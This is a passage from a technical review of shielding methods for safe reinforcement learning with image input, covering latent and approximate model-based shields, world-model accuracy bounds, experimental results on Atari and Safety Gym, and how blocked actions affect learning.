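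The winning region now consists of such sets instead of single states. From each set in the region, the agent has a way of acting that keeps it safe whichever member is the true state. If the designer's list of transitions and readings is complete, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. Memory also helps with objects that briefly vanish. If the designer specifies that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be present but invisible, the shield keeps the ghost's possible positions in the set while it is invisible.

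Neural networks fit this scheme badly because almost any misreading is possible, even if rare. The shield treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with 0.01%, so it has to protect the agent in both. On TaxiNet, the sets of possible states contain positions that require conflicting actions, and the winning region is empty. This explains why 91% of the runs got stuck. The remaining failures may stem from the way Scarbro and Mangal built the shield for this comparison. They used estimated rates, so a misreading that never appears in the data counts as impossible.

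The number of sets also grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. An action is allowed only if it passes the shield of every part the agent might be in. For a 16×16 version of Obstacle, this reduced the computing time from 105 minutes to 25. For the 20×20 version, computing one shield for the whole grid ran out of time, while computing the separate shields took 27 minutes.

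Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. But where they list the number of states for both methods, their largest environment has between 1.6 and 5 times as many states. All their tests use gridworlds with symbolic readings, not images.

Dividing the environment can also bring back the trap at the end of the horizon. The shield for each part is computed as if the agent could stay on the first squares beyond the border, and those squares are marked unsafe only if they are unsafe in themselves. If a border runs between the floor and the conveyor belt, the floor's shield allows the step onto the belt because the first belt square is dry. The belt's shield then has no safe action to offer. The formal proof counts this as blocking the agent before it reaches the acid, but a real belt would keep carrying the agent toward it. The designer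 therefore has to check that every square where the agent can enter a part belongs to that part's winning region.

### When the images no longer match the data

Conformal sets and misreading intervals both assume that future images resemble the labelled ones. A change of policy affects the intervals less, because they hold separately for each state, but this advantage depends on the states being fine-grained enough. For example, TaxiNet divides the distance from the centre line into five ranges. If the network reads positions near the edge of a range less accurately, an agent that spends more time there raises the error rate for that state.

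Neither method accounts for a change in the images, such as new colours or lighting. The intervals allow for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If a mistake never occurs in 200 images, the upper limit on its rate is 1.8%. With 20,000 images the limit is 0.02%, so the shield has less margin if new conditions make the mistake common.

Altered Atari games show how much such changes can affect a network that plays from pixels, although the available studies test agents, not shields. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml and colleagues recoloured the agent's boxer in Boxing. The six pixel-based agents scored between 77 and 99 points in the original game and between −7 and −1 in the recoloured one. In River Raid, new colours cut the scores of five agents from over 11,000 points to between 234 and 721.

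Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, distinguish changes in a game's appearance from changes in its rules. They trained some agents on ordinary screen images and others on masks, which show each object as a white rectangle on a black background. The agents trained on the original games, then played altered versions without further learning. The table gives the mean score over the middle half of the games.

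| Change | Screen images: original → altered | Masks: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance: Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 99 → 96 |
| Appearance: River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Appearance: Freeway, all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 33 |
| Rules: Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 |
| Rules: Pong, opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 11 |

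The masks protected the agents almost completely against new colours, but not against new rules. They can also remove information the agent needs. In River Raid, the masks don't show the river banks, and when the river was changed to run straight, the score fell from 8,077 to 2,705 with masks, but only from 7,849 to 6,689 with ordinary images.

OCAtari read the positions for the masks from the game's memory, so the new colours couldn't cause detection errors. The experiment therefore shows that an agent copes with new colours if something else finds the objects correctly, but not that a detector trained on the original colours would still find them.

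Scores also measure safety imperfectly. In Freeway, an agent that never leaves the kerb scores zero and never collides with a car. The drop from 33 to 0 therefore shows that the agent stopped making progress, but it doesn't show that the agent became more dangerous.

New colours can make a shield's assumed misreading rates wrong, while new rules can make its model of motion wrong even if every reading is correct. For example, a shield for Freeway might assume that every car moves on at each step. If a car has stopped in the bird's path, the shield predicts that the car's square will be free at the next step and lets the bird walk into it.

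## Looking ahead inside a learned model of the game

A shield can learn how a game works from play instead of taking the rules from an emulator or a designer. A neural network called a world model learns from the agent's frames, actions and safety labels to predict what will happen next, and the shield tries out actions in this model. Someone still has to write the labelling function, but they don't need to know how a ghost or a car moves.

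However, the predictions can be wrong. The agent also has to violate the safety rules during training, because the network learns to recognise danger from examples.

### How a world model predicts

Most of the shields below use world models from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents that train their policies on simulated play. A Dreamer model sums up the game so far in a latent state, a list of numbers with two parts. The memory $h_t$ carries information from step to step, and $z_t$ adds what the current frame $o_t$ shows. Three networks do the main work:

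$$\begin{aligned} \text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\ \text{reading:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\ \text{guess:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \end{aligned}$$

The first network updates the memory with the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$. The second encodes the new frame, and the third predicts that encoding without access to the frame. During play, the model uses the memory and the encoding. To look ahead, it replaces the encoding with the prediction, adds the agent's next action and repeats, so it can run for many steps without a new frame.

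Other networks use each latent state to estimate the expected reward and whether the game is over. Another redraws the frame, and training on its errors helps keep what is on the screen in the latent state. The memory can also hold things that a single frame doesn't show, such as the direction of the ball in Pong or the position of a ghost that has just flickered out of view.

Each prediction is a random draw, so simulating the same action several times produces different futures. The share that contain a violation is an estimate of the risk.

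### Latent shielding in a gridworld

He et al. built the first shield of this kind in 2021 and called the method latent shielding. They add a network that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. Before every action, the shield simulates a fixed number of futures that begin with the proposed action and then follow the agent's policy, plus a little random noise. If too many of these futures contain an unsafe state, the shield tests the other actions. If none passes, the agent takes a random action.

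Unlike this check, the emulator shield allows an action if at least one safe continuation exists. When the gun in Assault is close to overheating and the agent nearly always fires, latent shielding blocks the next shot, even if the agent could still stop firing afterwards. Latent shielding needs far less computation, because the number of simulated futures doesn't grow with the number of actions.

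He and colleagues tested the shield in a gridworld that the agent sees as a 64×64-pixel image. The agent collects targets and must avoid red squares for 500 steps. The map either stays the same or changes with every episode. The table gives averages over five agents trained from different random seeds.

| Map | Violations | No shield | Latent shield | Emulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
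| Fixed | during training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Generated | per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Generated | during training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |

On the generated maps, the share of steps with a violation fell from 6.7% to 0.9% in testing. Violations during training fell by only 8%, which is less than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 4,686 and 1,852). Training began with the shield off, and a model trained on a new map in every episode probably takes longer to become accurate.

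The emulator shield allowed no violations, so the violations under the latent shield were avoidable and came from its errors. It made these errors even though the task is easy to predict, because the red squares don't move, the agent can always stand still, and the shield looks only two steps ahead. The test therefore shows that a network can learn to recognise unsafe squares in an image, but not that it can predict danger far in advance.

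In a second task, a car drives towards a cliff and its controls sometimes repeat the previous action. The agent receives the distance and speed as numbers, so this task doesn't test shielding with image input. When the controls repeated the previous action half the time, the car went over the cliff an average of 0.18 times per test episode with the latent shield, 0.22 times with the emulator shield and 0.54 times without a shield. The results varied so much between episodes and agents that the difference between the two shields is only weak evidence that the latent shield is better.

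He and colleagues also had each agent's world model predict ten frames ahead and found the latent-shielded agent's predictions the most accurate. They suggest this is partly because the agent with the emulator shield never enters an unsafe state, so its model represents such states poorly. The same could happen with a learned shield that works well, because it prevents the unsafe states that its own model needs as examples. He and colleagues state that their shield doesn't guarantee safety in the real environment, since safety there depends on how accurately the model reproduces that environment.

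### The check on 512 simulated futures

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli developed latent shielding into approximate model-based shielding and applied it to Atari games. It goes through these steps at every decision:

1. Encode the current frame as a latent state.
2. Simulate 512 futures of 15 steps, or one second of play. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy, which the agent trains for reward alone.
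3. Add up the predicted costs in each future, and count the future as safe if the total stays below a threshold.
4. Execute the proposed action if at least 99% of the futures count as safe. Otherwise, let a backup policy choose.

The 99% comes from two settings. The designer tolerates a risk of $\Delta = 0.1$ and allows for an error of $\varepsilon = 0.09$ in the estimate, so the estimated probability of staying safe must be at least

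$$1 - \Delta + \varepsilon = 0.99.$$

The shield therefore allows an action only if at least 507 of the 512 futures count as safe. If the estimate is accurate to within 0.09, the true probability of staying safe after an allowed action is at least 0.9.

The costs replace the yes-or-no labels of latent shielding. During training, a state that breaks the safety formula has a cost of 10, and every other state has a cost of 0. The network that predicts the cost can output any number, so its predictions can reflect uncertainty about timing. If a laser will hit the player at either the next step or the one after, the network can assign a cost of 5 to each, and the total is still about 10.

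Each decision takes 512 × 15 = 7,680 steps of the world model, far fewer than a full search in the emulator can take, and a graphics processor can simulate the 512 futures in parallel. The shield is therefore fast enough to use throughout training, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli consider the emulator search too unwieldy for that.

### Safety critics

Simulating more than 15 steps would let the model's errors build up, so Goodall and Belardinelli instead use a safety critic to extend the check to 30 steps. The critic is a network that estimates the discounted future cost if the agent keeps following its task policy.

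The critic learns by comparing its cost estimate for one state with the predicted costs of the following steps plus its estimate for a later state. On the conveyor belt that ends in acid, its estimate rises first for the last belt square, then for the square before it, and so on up the belt. This process is a learned version of the deletion used to compute a gridworld shield, and it lets the shield avoid a trap beyond the simulated steps.

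The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a violation $k$ steps away adds $10 \times 0.997^{k-1}$ to the estimate. The shield's threshold is 9.17, the value for $k = 30$. A violation that is certain to occur within 30 steps adds at least 9.17, and a later one adds less. Two distant violations could otherwise add up to more than 9.17, so the critic treats every violation as the end of the game, which caps the estimate at 10.

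Beyond the 15 sampled steps, this rule detects a violation only if it is nearly certain, because the critic averages over possible outcomes. Suppose all 512 futures reach the fifteenth step safely, in a position from which the task policy has a 50% chance of crashing during the next second. A perfectly accurate critic then estimates a cost of about 5. Since this is below 9.17, the shield counts all 512 futures as safe and allows the action, although the risk over 30 steps is 50% and the designer tolerates only 10%. The shield would respond only to a crash risk above about 92%.

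The cost predictor has the same weakness within the first 15 steps. If it predicts a single cost of 8 for an ambiguous latent state, the future counts as safe. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a future with a total cost below the threshold contains no violation, but they assume true costs, which are always 0 or 10.

The shield trains two critics and uses the lower of their cost estimates, which also makes it more likely to allow actions. It does this because critics that overestimate the cost would make the agent too cautious. Both critics learn from simulated play, so they inherit the world model's errors.

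### How many futures are enough

Leaving the critics aside, Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many samples the estimate needs. If the model is perfect, the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, except with probability $\delta$, as long as the number of simulated futures $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 328 futures.

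A learned model isn't perfect, so a second theorem sets aside half of the allowed error for the model and leaves the other half for sampling. Halving the sampling error quadruples the number of futures:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The same settings now require 1,309 futures, more than twice the 512 used in the experiments. Goodall and Belardinelli say that 512 are enough under a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety, but they don't state that bound.

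An exact calculation shows that sampling is not the weak point of the guarantee. The proof requires at least 94.5% of futures in the model to be safe whenever at least 99% of the sampled futures are safe. If the share in the model were exactly 94.5%, at least 507 of 512 sampled futures would be safe about six times in 100 million. The formula requires so many samples because it has to hold for every possible share, including 50%, where random variation is largest.

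### How accurate the model must be

The second theorem also limits the model's error. It measures the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real game give to the same event. For a horizon of $n$ steps, this distance must satisfy

$$\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

for the next step from every state. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, the limit is 0.003. If the model puts the chance of a laser hit at 0 and the true chance is 0.4%, the model has already failed the test in that state. None of the Atari experiments measured this error.

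The limit should probably be even stricter. Over $n$ steps, per-step errors of $\alpha$ can change the probability of a safe run by up to about $n\alpha$, which is 0.09 here and would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for sampling. The proof in the paper's appendix gives $n\alpha/2 = 0.045$ because it compares how often the model and the game are in each state, averaged over the run, but whether a run is safe depends on all its steps together.

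Suppose the game kills the player with a probability of 0.3% at every step and the model leaves this out. The model then predicts complete safety, while the true risk over 30 steps is 8.6%, nearly twice the 4.5% allowed for model error in the proof. Under the usual bound, keeping the error within 4.5% requires $\alpha \le 0.0015$.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) in effect adopts this stricter limit. It requires the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$. With the same settings, this limit is 0.0000045, which by a standard inequality means that the total variation distance is at most 0.0015.

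Collecting enough data to verify such a limit is hard even in a gridworld. Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for a model that simply counts transitions. With four possible next squares, five actions and $\alpha = 0.003$, the formula requires about 15 million attempts at every action in every square, more than the 10 million steps in a whole training run of their Atari experiments. The formula is a worst-case bound, so fewer attempts may be enough in practice, but an Atari agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

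The interval-based shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this gap, but they need a list of states to keep counts for, and pixel observations don't provide one.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Dreamer's training reduces the error they need to limit. Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's distribution over latent states after seeing a frame and its prediction before seeing it. They prove that if the latent state retains everything relevant from past frames, the error in predicting the game's true state is no larger than the error in predicting the next latent state. They say only that they hope their guarantee follows from this result.

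The training loss is an average, but the theorem requires the model's error to stay below a limit in every state. A model could be perfect in 9,999 out of 10,000 states and completely wrong in the last, and its average total variation distance would be 0.0001, a thirtieth of the limit. If a laser is about to hit the player in that last state, the shield fails when the player needs it. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the limit may only need to hold in safety-relevant states, but a shielded agent tends to visit few of the dangerous ones, so the model has little data about them.

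The theorem's condition about the latent state can also fail. A model that encoded every frame as the same latent state would predict the next one perfectly, but that state would contain no information about the game. Training the model to reconstruct the frames prevents this extreme case but does little to ensure that small objects are encoded. A laser two pixels wide and one pixel high covers 0.05% of a 64×64 image, so leaving it out barely changes the loss.

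The loss also doesn't measure the model's error directly. If a coin toss decides what happens next, even a perfect model can't predict the result, and the divergence stays high. In DreamerV3, the version used in the main Atari experiments, a setting called free bits stops training from reducing the divergence once it falls below 1, a threshold more than 200,000 times the limit in the 2024 theorem.

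Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured how such gaps affect a real robot arm. In one test, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. The researchers trained one Dreamer model on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and infrared images. The safety filter that used the first model failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, and the filter that used the second never failed.

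Most of this problem did not show up in the usual measure of accuracy. A simple classifier that used the encoded camera images labelled 87% of moments correctly, but its accuracy was only 63% when the safe and unsafe classes had equal weight, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The imbalance between safe and unsafe moments can be much greater in Atari. An unshielded agent in Assault commits a violation in about 0.2% of steps, so a network that always predicts "safe" would be right about 99.8% of the time.

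In the other test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera can't show whether the bottle is full until rice spills. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-based model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger, only one spill got such a low estimate. An Atari game can create the same difficulty when a shark enters from outside the screen, because no earlier frame shows it.

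### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 with and without the shield on five games, with sticky actions and four frames per decision. They also trained three other agents for comparison. One is DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, which subtracts a weighted predicted cost from the reward and increases the weight while the cost is too high. The other two, IQN and Rainbow, learn without a world model and have no access to the safety labels. Each agent trained for 10 million steps per game, and the table gives all violations during training.

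| Game | DreamerV3 | With shield | With Lagrangian penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

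The shield reduced violations in every game. The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the five agents in every game except Enduro, where IQN and Rainbow both crashed less often. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to Enduro.

The paper doesn't specify whether a violation is a single time step or a whole incident. The labels and costs apply to time steps, so the totals probably do too. The figure for Double Dunk also points that way, since 877,499 separate incidents would mean a new one every 0.8 seconds. On this reading, the totals convert to the following rates:

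| Game | Reduction | Violations per 1,000 steps, without → with shield | Average time between violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 33% | 1.9 → 1.3 | 53 s |
| Double Dunk | 92% | 87.7 → 6.6 | 10 s |
| Enduro | 21% | 16.8 → 13.2 | 5 s |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97% | 42.7 → 1.1 | 61 s |
| Seaquest | 45% | 7.4 → 4.0 | 17 s |

If one incident, such as a player standing out of bounds, lasts several steps, the real gaps between incidents are longer. The reductions could also overstate how many incidents a shield prevents, because ending each incident sooner lowers the count too.

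The shield is meant to allow up to a 10% risk of a violation over 30 steps. If the risk is constant, that is about 0.35% per step, or 3.5 violations per 1,000 steps. Violation rates were below this level in Assault and Kung-Fu Master and above it in Seaquest, Double Dunk and Enduro. The higher rates don't prove that the estimates were wrong, because violations can come in clusters and some happen while the backup policy is in control. The limit is also lenient, because a five-minute game contains 150 periods of 30 steps, and with a 10% risk in each, almost every game would have a violation.

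### How far to trust the Atari figures

Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent with only one random seed per game because they had limited computing resources, so the table doesn't show how much the totals vary by chance. Results improved in all five games, which is some evidence of a real effect. If the shield did nothing, this would happen by luck once in 32 times.

The size of the effect in a single game is much less certain, especially in Assault. An earlier experiment by Goodall and Belardinelli used the same Assault formula with DreamerV2, the previous version of the learning algorithm. That agent had 11,726 violations without a shield, fewer than the later agent's 12,638 with one. The choice of learning algorithm, or the random seed, can matter as much as the shield.

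The earlier experiment also used one seed per game, and the shield again reduced violations, by 27% in Assault and by 69% in Seaquest under a different formula. The scores were less consistent, and a best score from a single training run depends heavily on luck. In Seaquest, the shielded agent's best episode scored 7,040 points in the earlier experiment, against 11,400 without the shield, and 145,550 in the later one, against 4,860.

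The Lagrangian penalty did poorly, with more violations than plain DreamerV3 in two games. Goodall and Belardinelli used settings that other researchers had chosen for a set of robot simulations, and they acknowledge that the penalty may need more tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a carefully tuned penalty would do on Atari.

The totals also include the start of training, when the world model, the critics and the backup policy have learned almost nothing. The guarantee can't apply then because the world model is far too inaccurate. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method offers few guarantees early in training and suggest starting from recorded or expert play. The totals cover only training, so they don't show how often the finished agents break the rules.

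### Five seeds on simulated robots

The 2024 study by Goodall and Belardinelli provides stronger evidence, from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot uses 64×64 camera images to drive to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. In the harder PointGoal2 task, it must also avoid vases. Each result is an average over five seeds with a 95% confidence interval.

The original shield gave unstable results here. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies conflict, with the task policy steering through a hazard and the backup policy braking, so the robot makes no progress. They therefore also penalised the task policy for predicted costs and tested three versions of this penalty. The table compares the simplest version with the Lagrangian agent.

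| Task | Training steps | Violations, shield and simple penalty | Violations, Lagrangian | Reward, shield → Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 17.3 → 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 10.6 → 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 28,639 ± 4,644 | 8.9 → 11.2 |

Violations were 43% to 63% lower with the shield, and the intervals don't overlap in any task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other two penalties gave similar results. The shielded agents still had violations in about 1% to 2% of training steps, and they learned more slowly than the Lagrangian agent. When Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on PointGoal1 to 10 million steps, the version with the simple penalty appeared to become unstable, while the versions with the two more elaborate penalties were more stable.

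The table doesn't isolate the shield's contribution, because the shielded agents also have a penalty. The experiments don't measure the world model's error, so they support the method in practice but don't show that the theorem applies to it.

### Newer shields with learned models

Approximate model-based shielding simulates the task policy after the proposed action. RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in 2026, simulates the backup policy instead and allows the action if the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit. The agent can then take an action even if its task policy would afterwards lead it into danger, as long as the backup policy could still keep it safe.

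RECREG also divides the total allowed risk among the steps of an episode, so that small risks can't add up without limit. With a total of 10% and 1,000 steps, each action may carry a risk of up to 0.01%. Simulation alone can hardly verify a risk this small. If 512 simulated futures are all safe, the true risk could still be as high as 0.6%.

Most of the theory concerns environments small enough to store in a table, where RECREG can estimate transition probabilities from counts. A version for images combines DreamerV3 with simulated futures and safety critics. Goodall and Belardinelli report that it reliably reduces violations compared with similar DreamerV3 methods. But its guarantee holds only "under correct model calibration", which, again, a low training loss doesn't establish.

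Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, measure the prediction error instead of assuming a limit on it. Their world model predicts the encoding of the next image rather than the image itself, and stays fixed after training. One added network turns its predictions into the robot's motion relative to its surroundings, and another finds unsafe areas in the current image. The researchers then compare predicted with actual motion on calibration data and use conformal prediction to set a margin around each predicted path, with a separate width for each number of steps ahead. The shield checks these widened paths against the physical constraints and keeps a backup manoeuvre available.

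In three sets of tests, the robot completed 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of its runs without any observed violation. Removing either the shield or the calibrated margins made the results worse. The margins come from errors in the final motion estimate, so they cover mistakes in both the encoding and the prediction, and nobody has to show that the model is accurate to 0.0015 in every state. They don't cover a hazard that the second network fails to find in the image, and they are reliable only while new situations resemble the calibration data.

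## Choosing another action after a block, and learning behind the shield

JEPA-Shield keeps a backup manoeuvre ready in case it has to block an action, while other pixel-based shields look for a replacement only after the block. The choice of replacement affects safety. It also affects learning, because the agent learns from the consequences of an action it didn't choose.

### Four ways to replace an action

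| Shield | Replacement | If no action passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator shield | the agent's next choice that starts a safe path | the agent's first choice |
| VSRL | a random draw from the allowed actions | not defined |
| Latent shielding | another action that passes the same check | a random action |
| Approximate model-based shielding | the backup policy's action | the shield doesn't search for one |

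The emulator shield stays closest to the agent's own ranking of actions. The agent ranks actions by expected reward, which doesn't show how narrowly each one avoids danger, so the replacement may have only one safe continuation. If the search finds no safe path, the shield by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues returns control to the agent. The finding that no safe path exists is reliable if the simulator is exact and the labels are correct.

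Hunt and colleagues assume that a safe action always exists, so their algorithm does not specify what to do if the monitor rejects every action.

The latent shield of He and colleagues can wrongly reject every action because it relies on a few futures simulated with a learned model (20 in the gridworld). These futures follow the agent's own policy, so even standing still next to a red square fails the check if the policy would then step onto the square. When this happens, the random action used instead may be worse than the one the agent chose.

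When approximate model-based shielding blocks an action, a backup policy chooses another. Goodall and Belardinelli train this policy in the world model with the same method as the task policy, but to minimise the expected discounted cost and ignore reward. A designer who already has a good backup, such as braking in a car, can use that instead.

The shield simulates only futures that follow the task policy, so it plays the backup policy's action without checking it. It can therefore block a proposed action that carries a 2% risk and play a backup action that carries a 5% risk. This is most likely early in training, when the backup policy has learned little. Simulating the backup policy as well would let the shield play the safer of the two actions, but it would take another 7,680 steps of the world model at each blocked decision.

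The task policy regains control at the next step and may propose the same action again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy with no information about its shield can trigger repeated overrides and make the system oscillate.

### VSRL's convergence theorem

Hunt and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, and the environment, which now includes the shield, returns the next image and the reward. For an allowed action, nothing changes. For a blocked action $a$, the transition probabilities become the average over the allowed actions:

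$$P'(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Allowed}(s)|} \sum_{b \in \mathrm{Allowed}(s)} P(s,b,s').$$

The expected reward changes in the same way.

Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in this modified environment earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one. The proof has two parts:

- A safe policy never proposes a blocked action, so it behaves the same and earns the same in both environments.
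- Every policy in the modified environment matches some safe policy in the original. If a policy proposes a blocked action 50% of the time and two allowed actions 30% and 20% of the time, the shield splits the 50% equally. The result is the same as that of a safe policy that picks the two actions 55% and 45% of the time.

Therefore, no policy in the modified environment can beat the best safe policy, which is also available there. Hunt and colleagues conclude from this that an algorithm that learns the best policy without the shield will learn the best safe policy with it.

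The theorem assumes that every state the agent reaches has an allowed action and that the monitor stays the same throughout training. The proof also treats each image as a complete state, which a single frame of Pong is not. "Safe" means safe according to the monitor, so if the monitor requires an extra metre of distance to allow for detector errors, the theorem guarantees only the best policy among those that keep this distance.

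The learning algorithm must also converge. Hunt and colleagues assume convergence in the original environment, but the agent learns in the modified one, and convergence in one doesn't guarantee convergence in the other. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem in a similar theorem by requiring an algorithm that converges in every environment with fixed rules and bounded rewards. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to converge in general, so the theorem doesn't show that VSRL's neural network will find the best policy.

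Oh and colleagues also assume that the shield is fixed and perfect, meaning that it never changes and that it blocks all unsafe actions and no safe ones. In their tests on simulated robots, the shielded agents had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unshielded agents. A shield based on a learned world model meets neither condition, because it makes mistakes and changes whenever the model does.

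### Does a rejecting shield mislead the learner?

Yang and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that a blocking shield can lead to a worse policy even if it has perfect safety information. The shield they describe makes the agent draw actions from its policy $\pi$ until one is allowed, so the agent acts according to a different policy, $\pi^+$, which contains only allowed actions. If the learning algorithm updates $\pi$ as if the accepted action had come directly from it, the update uses the wrong probabilities.

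The size of the error can be calculated. For an allowed action,

$$\log \pi^+(a \mid s) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log P_\pi(\mathit{safe} \mid s),$$

where $P_\pi(\mathit{safe} \mid s)$ is the probability that a first draw from $\pi$ passes. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO weight the gradient of this logarithm by a score $\Psi$ for how well the action turned out. Using $\pi$ instead of $\pi^+$ adds the average score times the gradient of $\log P_\pi(\mathit{safe} \mid s)$ to the expected update. If the average score is negative, the extra term teaches the agent to propose more blocked actions.

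PPO measures each result against the average for that state. If the estimates are exact, the average score is zero and the error disappears from the first update. But PPO uses each batch of experience several times (15 in Yang and colleagues' work), and it stops reinforcing an action once its probability has risen by more than 10%. If the chance of proposing an allowed action rises from 50% to 56%, each allowed action appears 12% more likely even if $\pi^+$ hasn't changed, so PPO stops reinforcing these actions too early.

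Results in the paper's appendix allow a fairly direct test. With perfect sensors, both shields remove the same actions. When the researchers also switch off the probabilistic agent's safety penalty, the main remaining difference is that this agent updates $\pi^+$ instead of $\pi$. The table shows normalised reward and normalised violations, averaged over the six settings.

| Agent, with perfect sensors | Reward | Violations |
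|---|---|---|
| Blocking shield, updates $\pi$ | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Probabilistic shield without penalty, updates $\pi^+$ | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The agent that updates $\pi^+$ earned more reward in all six settings and had fewer violations in five; neither agent had any in the sixth. This result supports the objection to shields that draw again and record the accepted action. It also explains the blocking shield's poor results in Car Racing better than the sensors do.

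The objection doesn't apply to VSRL as Hunt and colleagues designed it. Their shield returns only the next image and the reward, so the learner records the action it proposed. That action came from $\pi$, and the image and reward are the modified environment's response to it. Yang and colleagues cite Hunt and colleagues in support of their objection, but Hunt and colleagues give the risk that drawing only from the safe part of the agent's policy "may interfere with training" as a reason for choosing a different design. The blocking shield that Yang and colleagues call VSRL uses the design that Hunt and colleagues rejected.

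Recording the proposed action causes a different problem if the shield learns from the same data. In the pseudocode that He and colleagues publish for latent shielding, the agent stores its proposed action with the image that followed the replacement action. Suppose the agent proposes "right", onto a red square, and the shield moves it left. The stored data then pair "right" with an image of the agent on the safe square to the left. A world model trained on this data may predict that "right" is harmless, and the shield, which relies on that model, may then allow it. VSRL avoids this problem because its monitor doesn't learn from play. A latent shield could avoid it by storing both actions and training the world model on the executed one.

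### Switching on a learned shield gradually

A learned shield needs experience to tell safe states from unsafe ones, but it also limits the experience the agent collects. He and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new network happens to label every state unsafe. In their algorithm, the agent then acts at random and receives a penalty instead of the reward at every step. The resulting data contain no useful information about rewards, and random moves explore the map poorly.

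A learned shield can drift towards blocking too much, because wrongly allowing an action tends to get corrected, while wrongly blocking one may not. If the shield wrongly marks a corridor as unsafe, it keeps the agent out, so the agent never collects the images that would correct the label. If it wrongly labels a red square safe, the agent may step onto the square and receive a violation signal from the environment, which can be used to correct the label.

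He and colleagues start training with the shield off and switch it on once the model stops getting better at predicting violations. In the gridworld they used a fixed schedule:

| Episodes | Shield |
|---|---|
| first 10 | off |
| 11 to 20 | on in every third episode |
| 21 to 30 | on in every second episode |
| from 31 | always on |

The agent takes random actions in the first five episodes. The shield also becomes stricter during training. At first, it blocks an action if more than 50% of the simulated futures are unsafe, and this limit falls to 12.5% by the end.

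He and colleagues tested the schedule by comparing agents with and without it over the first 100 training episodes on the fixed map, using five trained agents. Both groups started with about the same reward, but the agents with the schedule consistently earned more after that. The comparison doesn't cover violations, which matter because the schedule leaves the agent unprotected in about 22 of the first 30 episodes, or 11,000 steps. The schedule may improve learning and still cause more violations at the start, so it suits a simulated grid better than a robot that can break.

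In their April 2023 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli say that approximate shielding needs neither a schedule nor a penalty for blocked actions. This may be because another policy, which is also learning, chooses the action after a block, and the agent still records the true reward. A shield that wrongly blocks every action would still keep the task policy from acting, so the method only reduces the problem.

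### Removing the shield after training

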